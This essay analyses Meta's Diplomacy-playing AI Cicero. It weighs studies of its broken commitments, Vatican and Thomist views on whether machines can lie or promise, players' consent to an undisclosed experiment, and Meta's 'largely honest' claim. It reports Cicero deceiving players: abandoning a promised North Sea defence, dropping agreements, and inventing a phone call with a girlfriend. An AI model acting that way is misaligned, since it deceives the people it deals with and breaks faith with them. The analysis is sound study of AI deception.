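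Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they were planning. They also labeled their own messages as truthful, neutral or lies, and said which incoming messages they thought were lies. The researchers then used a program to extract the moves a sender had agreed to make, and counted a broken commitment if one of those moves was missing from the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
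|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero. They count a broken commitment as deception even if the sender only changed plans and didn't tell the other player, because the other player is still misled. Aquinas would call that faithlessness, so their figures are closer to a rate of broken promises than to a rate of lies. They have no rate of lies for Cicero, which couldn't label its own messages.

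The percentages also make the difference between Cicero and people look larger than it is, because Cicero talked more. In conversations between Cicero and people, Cicero broke 53 commitments and the people broke 63. The detection was also rough. In a sample the researchers checked, only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the detection missed about three in ten of the real ones. The safest conclusion is that Cicero broke specific commitments about as often as the people it played against, or somewhat less often.

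People believed the opposite, suspecting 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. But they were poor judges. They suspected 162 lies in the messages between people and senders admitted to 45, but only five messages were in both groups. People were also more willing to lie to Cicero, which received 273 of the 318 lies they admitted to.

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful when a player made the suggested move and hadn't been planning it before the talks. Cicero and people both made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to one another.

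These results are compatible with the cases that Park and colleagues found. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages a game, or about 5,100 in the 40 league games. If it had broken commitments there at the rate Wongkamjan and colleagues measured, their program would have flagged about 39 messages. Half of those might be false alarms, but that would still leave about twenty real cases in the transcripts. A reader would probably find more in the same number of messages between people.

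The low rate may also leave out the kinds of promises that Park and colleagues describe. The program looked for promised moves that were missing from the orders. A promise to stay out of an area includes no such move, and the researchers say the program couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance. In their example, it missed the deception when a person playing Italy falsely assured Cicero, playing Turkey, that he was open to working together against Austria.

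Park and colleagues' further claim, that repeated deception helped Cicero to its overwhelming victory in game 438141, is harder to accept. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another with different abilities to communicate. Copies that sent sensible messages about moves gained only about 0.2 of a supply center over copies that sent random messages, and the true effect might be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8, and Cicero played France in game 438141. People may be easier to exploit than copies of Cicero, so deception could have mattered more in Meta's games, but Cicero chose moves well enough to win many of them without it.

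### If a person had done the same

If a human player had sent Cicero's messages and given its orders, what kind of wrong each broken alliance would be depends partly on whether promises made in the game are binding. Whether a program can lie or break faith at all is a separate question.

| Case | If in-game promises bind | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the North Sea | Lying promise, or at best a sincere promise dropped without excuse | A lie, or at best no wrong |
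| Demilitarized zone | Probably a sincere promise dropped without excuse | Probably no wrong |
| Peace with Russia | Sincere promise dropped, with an excuse that probably fails | No wrong in the attack itself |
| Phone call | Lie about matters outside the game | The same |

The North Sea messages would justify a harsher verdict on a person than on Cicero. People don't normally abandon a plot, sincerely promise to defend its victim, and then take up the plot again as soon as the victim agrees. If a human playing France sent those messages in that order, England could reasonably conclude that he had been lying.

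Even if he really did change his mind twice, he would need an excuse for dropping the promise, and it is hard to find one. The pieces on the board don't move while the players are negotiating, so a change of circumstances could only come from what somebody said. As far as the quoted messages show, the only news was that England had accepted his offer. England's trust doesn't excuse him, just as Italy couldn't justify taking Trieste because Austria had relied on Italy's word and left it empty. When he wrote to Germany, he also knew that England was still counting on him, and he said nothing to England.

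He might argue that he had already committed himself to Germany, and that a promise can't bind if it conflicts with an earlier one. If so, he didn't owe England his support in defending the North Sea. But he would have deceived England when he promised it, because he had made the arrangement with Germany himself and knew he wasn't free to offer that support.

The case against the player who agreed to the demilitarized zone is weaker. The messages that Park and colleagues quote contain no sign that he was already planning an attack, but also no sign of an excuse, such as a hostile move by England. He also turned to Germany quickly. If he never meant the zone to last beyond the current turn, and knew that England expected it to, he made a lying promise about how long he would keep out.

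The attack on Russia comes closest to breaking a promise with an excuse. Fear of a stab can release a player from his promise if he has good evidence that his ally has already turned against him. This player mentions only that Russia had easy gains in Turkey, which gave Russia an alternative to attacking him. He could have left a unit at home to guard against a stab. His fear might make him less blameworthy, but it wouldn't release him from the agreement. If he made up the fear afterward to calm Russia, he also lied.

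A player who invents a phone call with his girlfriend to explain his absence has told an ordinary lie. In Aquinas's classification, it is a useful lie if he tells it to keep the other player's trust, and a small one because the false belief does nobody serious harm. The rule about negotiations doesn't excuse the lie, because a player who accepts that alliances may break hasn't agreed to hear false stories about why his opponent left the table.

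The claim that Cicero changed its mind matters most if in-game promises don't bind. If they do bind, England has a complaint even if Cicero made its promise sincerely and broke it later. If they don't, a player who sincerely offered to defend the North Sea and then dropped the plan has done nothing wrong, while one who never meant it has still lied. On Aquinas's strict view, England's agreement to play doesn't excuse that lie. Austriaco would probably say that it was only a move in a bluffing game, so neither player did wrong in the North Sea case, though his theory wouldn't excuse the phone call.

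## Who is unfaithful when a machine breaks an agreement

Cicero, a program, sent England a message promising support in the North Sea and then told Germany to attack. England would know to blame a person who did this, but it is unclear whether a program can promise anything. If it can't, the people who built and ran Cicero may owe England something instead.

### Whether Cicero is like an animal

In Catholic accounts, a promise must be a free and deliberate act, and a lie must come from someone who wills to say something false. Aquinas denies that animals do either, though they plainly communicate. He says they act by natural instinct, "and a manifestation is the result". For Aquinas, a statement is an act of reason that compares a sign with the thing it signifies, so a dog that growls at a stranger shows its anger without stating it.

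Cicero resembles the dog in some ways, with training in place of instinct. When its planner chose a move into Bulgaria, the language model produced a request for support because people had written similar words before similar moves. Austria learned something about the plan, but that doesn't mean anything in the program meant to tell Austria.

Unlike a dog, which doesn't check its growl against its mood, Cicero had a filter for contradictions. The filter discarded messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely to the reader. This comes close to comparing a sign with the thing signified, which Aquinas treats as the work of reason.

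A Thomist can answer that the filter compared two probabilities, as a thermostat compares two temperatures without judging that the room is cold. Someone who understands "I'll leave Galicia empty" knows what would make it true and why Austria cares. This reply seems fair, but it shifts the reason Cicero couldn't promise largely from instinct to a lack of understanding and will. The remark about animals doesn't prove that a program that bargains in whole sentences lacks either.

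Whether Cicero agreed freely is a separate difficulty. It gave whichever orders scored highest and selected its messages partly at random, and neither process looks much like consenting to an obligation.

### What the Vatican teaches about machines

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, holds that between a machine and a human being, only the human is truly a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It says that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a "technical choice" by fixed criteria or statistical inference, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Cicero combined the two machine methods Francis mentions when it chose its orders, weighing an expected score against a statistical estimate of what people would do.

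The Vatican adds that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Its statement about moral agency isn't limited to current machines. That statement rests on what a person is, so better performance alone wouldn't change it, even though the word "currently" might seem to leave room for a future machine that could promise.

Because the machine isn't responsible, the Vatican wants people to identify who is. Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and its users share that responsibility. Someone who delegates a power to a machine remains responsible for that power. The Vatican recognizes that a system may learn in ways its makers can't reconstruct, but holds that the system still pursues goals people assigned to it.

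Cicero's makers were also its users, so there is less room for maker and user to blame each other. The researchers at Meta decided how little an earlier conversation would count when Cicero chose its final orders, even though none of them needed to decide that it should abandon England in the North Sea.

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that AI simulates "consciousness and responsibility" as well as voices and faces. He wrote that no one can escape personal responsibility for the future that people are building. He asked developers to be open about the design principles behind their models, so that users can give informed consent. He also wanted people to learn to treat these systems as tools.

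The Church has since given the subject more weight. Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* describes the papal encyclical of that name as a leap from the earlier note by Vatican departments, because the encyclical has the full authority of Catholic social teaching.

A reader who suspects that machines can think can still accept much of what the Vatican concludes about responsibility. A man who trains a guard dog and lets it loose is responsible if it bites someone, however much the dog understands.

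### The case that functional intentions are enough

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would reject the Thomist's starting point. They hold that a state is an intention because of what it does, such as guiding behavior and responding to new information, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view, on which a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it lets us reliably predict its behavior.

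Meta's researchers give an example in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that suits this view well. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and asked whether England wanted to call the fight off. The researchers show what it planned after three different replies:

- England offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero withdraws the fleet as agreed and begins moving its armies away from the coast.
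- England says that it can't trust Cicero not to stab it. Cicero uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
- England offers to leave the Channel if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

A functionalist would say that Cicero made an offer, understood the replies and acted on them sensibly. If a human player had done the same, nobody would ask for further proof that he had intentions.

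On the same approach, a program lies if its message contradicts its plan and it sends the message because of the false belief it will produce. Cicero had part of what this requires, since one of its filters scored messages by the recipient's likely response. If Cicero's promise to England contradicted its plan and passed that filter because England's likely response was useful, a functionalist could reasonably call the promise a lie.

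Small children tell lies before anyone holds them fully responsible, so Cicero might be able to lie even if it isn't a full moral agent and can't be guilty. The Catholic answer is that a child who lies about a broken cup already knows what the words mean and wants to fool somebody, and that responsibility grows out of those same abilities. Functionalists think that understanding and wanting also consist in performing certain functions, so the two sides disagree about what a mind is.

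The Vatican objects that measuring intelligence by results ignores how a system produces them. This is a good objection to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its behavior from a human's, but it is weaker against functionalists who also examine a program's internal workings. The Vatican also worries that people will come to value one another for the work they can do. But someone can think that a program has intentions and still hold that human dignity doesn't depend on ability.

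Even by functional standards, Cicero hardly counts as able to make promises. A promise has to place some constraint on the promiser even after he finds a reason to do something else, and Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message. DeepMind's programs couldn't chat, but they came closer to promising because signing a contract removed the forbidden orders from their choices. So a functionalist might accuse Cicero of an occasional lie, but hardly of breaking faith. He and the Vatican would disagree more sharply about a program that kept its commitments from turn to turn and then broke one.

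### Whether Meta gave its word through Cicero

If Cicero couldn't promise, perhaps Meta promised through it. People can commit themselves through machines. A railway that installs a ticket machine owes a journey to anyone who pays, even though no employee knows about the sale, because the railway set up the machine to sell tickets on its behalf.

The researchers didn't break a promise when Cicero's orders differed from its messages, because Meta didn't present those messages as its own promises. The person playing England thought they were dealing with the person playing France, and no one at Meta promised to defend the North Sea.

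Cicero's developers at Meta knew that people would move their fleets because of what Cicero told them. On Grisez's view, anyone who knowingly raises another person's hopes has some responsibility for them. But the players had accepted the same risk from every opponent, and if their agreements with one another weren't binding, Meta owes the person playing England nothing for a lost fleet. That player's stronger complaint is that they hadn't clearly agreed to play against a program.

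### What the players knew

The website webDiplomacy told its users that it had taken part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. Nobody told the 82 opponents that a particular game included an agent, and they couldn't see one another's usernames during games. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, no message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were facing a program. In a chat after a game, one player mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts. When the experiment ended, the researchers told everyone, asked for permission before publishing conversations, and gave players a way to contact them.

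Defenders of the experiment can point to the site's general notice. A blog post from the week of the announcement, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), says the terms of service warned players that they might meet an automated agent. The researchers describe a weaker notice, which mentioned only that *certain* modes include programs. A player could reasonably conclude from this that an ordinary league game doesn't.

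Anonymity doesn't settle the question either. A player who joins an anonymous game agrees not to know which person he is facing, but he may never have considered that his opponent might be a machine.

The rule that nothing said in negotiations is binding covers what players tell one another about their plans. It does not excuse Meta, which was running an experiment on the players and took part in the game only through its program, Cicero. Aquinas's permission to hide a battle plan would let Cicero keep quiet about its fleets. That permission is much harder to extend to the researchers, who had no enemies in the league and depended on the players' cooperation.

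The researchers had a serious reason for not telling players about the program, since players who hunted for it would have spoiled the comparison with human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games in which people knew that a program was taking part. Cicero received 69% of the messages people sent but 86% of the lies they admitted to, which supports the researchers' concern.

But those games also show that researchers can tell people about the program and still learn a lot. The blog post suggested rerunning Meta's study with an explicit warning, partly to see whether good players would find weaknesses or unite against the machine. Meta could also have told the league that some games that fall would include a program, without saying which. Patients in a drug trial agree to something similar when they accept that they may receive a placebo. Some players would have become suspicious,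 and a few would have accused human players of being programs, but those who stayed would have known what they were agreeing to.

The players' acceptance of the site's terms therefore seems too vague to count as informed consent to playing an undisclosed machine. The wrong was probably small, since the players lost at most a couple of hours to each game and the site removed personal information before the program received their messages. Asking permission before publishing was right, but permission given after the games can't make the original consent informed.

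The Vatican says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so for fraudulent purposes is a grave violation that could erode social trust. Meta's purpose was research, so the graver charge doesn't apply. The general warning does apply to some extent, because the researchers wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human. Not telling players that Cicero was an AI might by itself count as hiding the truth, but Cicero also claimed to have a girlfriend. No one at Meta intended that statement, so it wasn't a lie by Aquinas's definition. But Meta's researchers should have expected such claims, because a program that learns to talk from people will sometimes talk as if it had a human life.

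The Vatican published its note more than two years after these games, so blaming the researchers for ignoring it would be unfair, though the duty not to deceive people is much older than the note.

### What Meta owed the league

Meta needed webDiplomacy's cooperation. It licensed the site's records for training, and Cicero entered games through a connection that removed personal details. The researchers thanked K. Kuliukas for providing the data and supporting their work. Nothing suggests they tricked the site or broke their agreement with it.

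webDiplomacy could let Meta use its servers, but it couldn't waive a player's claim to know that he was part of an experiment, because only the person who holds a claim can give it up. The site also had its own duty to those players, who relied on it, not Meta, for an honest description of the games. On the Vatican's account of shared responsibility, the site would have to answer for its part.

Cicero's entry may also have been unfair to the other competitors. It won an eight-game tournament, so the best human entrant finished second to an undisclosed program. This hardly matters if the organizers knew and had a separate prize or ranking for people. Otherwise, Meta owed the entrants a corrected result. Revealing the program afterward at least made that correction possible.

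### Meta's public claim of honesty

When Meta described Cicero as largely honest, it was addressing people outside the game. This removes the excuse that protects players:

1. The rule that negotiations don't bind can excuse a player only because the others accepted it.
2. Someone who reads a scientific paper or a company's web page has accepted no such rule.
3. So Meta's description has to meet the ordinary standard of truthfulness, even though its subject is a program that plays a game full of lies.

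Meta was describing what it had built, not committing to do anything, so its claim wasn't a promise to the public. If the description was wrong, the fault would be against truthfulness rather than fidelity.

The subject of a lie can also make it more serious. Aquinas treats a false opinion about scientific knowledge as a real injury to the person who holds it. A lie in *Science*, where the paper appeared, would matter far more than a lie about a fleet in Denmark, because it could mislead people who are deciding whether to trust programs with real negotiations.

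But by Aquinas's definition, an inaccurate claim is a lie only if the speaker wills to say something untrue. If Meta's researchers wrongly believed that Cicero was largely honest, their claim was a mistake, and critics who call it a lie have gone beyond the evidence.

Meta can make a good case that the claim was accurate in the sense it intended. Cicero's designers tied its messages to the moves it was planning, and they were willing to lose many messages to enforce this. In one test, the filter for contradictions discarded 24% of the messages it checked. The researchers also admitted Cicero's lapses almost as soon as they made the claim, both in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* and in Mike Lewis's post.

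Most people mean more by "honest". If a friend describes a business partner as honest, we expect the partner to keep his agreements as well as mean them when he makes them. Aquinas, quoting Augustine, says that a figurative statement asserts what the people it is addressed to understand by it. The same should hold for a word that has one meaning among researchers and another for the public. A careful reader of the paper can work out the narrower meaning, but someone who sees only the heading on Meta's page about using honesty as a tactic probably can't, and would be surprised to learn how little an earlier promise mattered when there was a good move to make.

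It still doesn't look like a lie, because people who want to deceive the public don't usually publish the evidence against their claims. Meta released the code and the transcripts in which Park and colleagues found the broken alliances, and one of Cicero's builders disclosed the girlfriend message.

Carelessness is a more plausible charge. The researchers had the transcripts first and could have checked them for broken agreements before choosing the word "honest". Catholic moralists don't fully excuse ignorance that a person could have overcome. The charge became stronger after Park and colleagues published their cases, which gave Meta a specific reason to check its description. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, which affects how much harm the program could do but not whether the description was true.

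Meta could easily have made a correction by writing that Cicero usually planned to make the moves it described, and that it dropped them when it found better ones.
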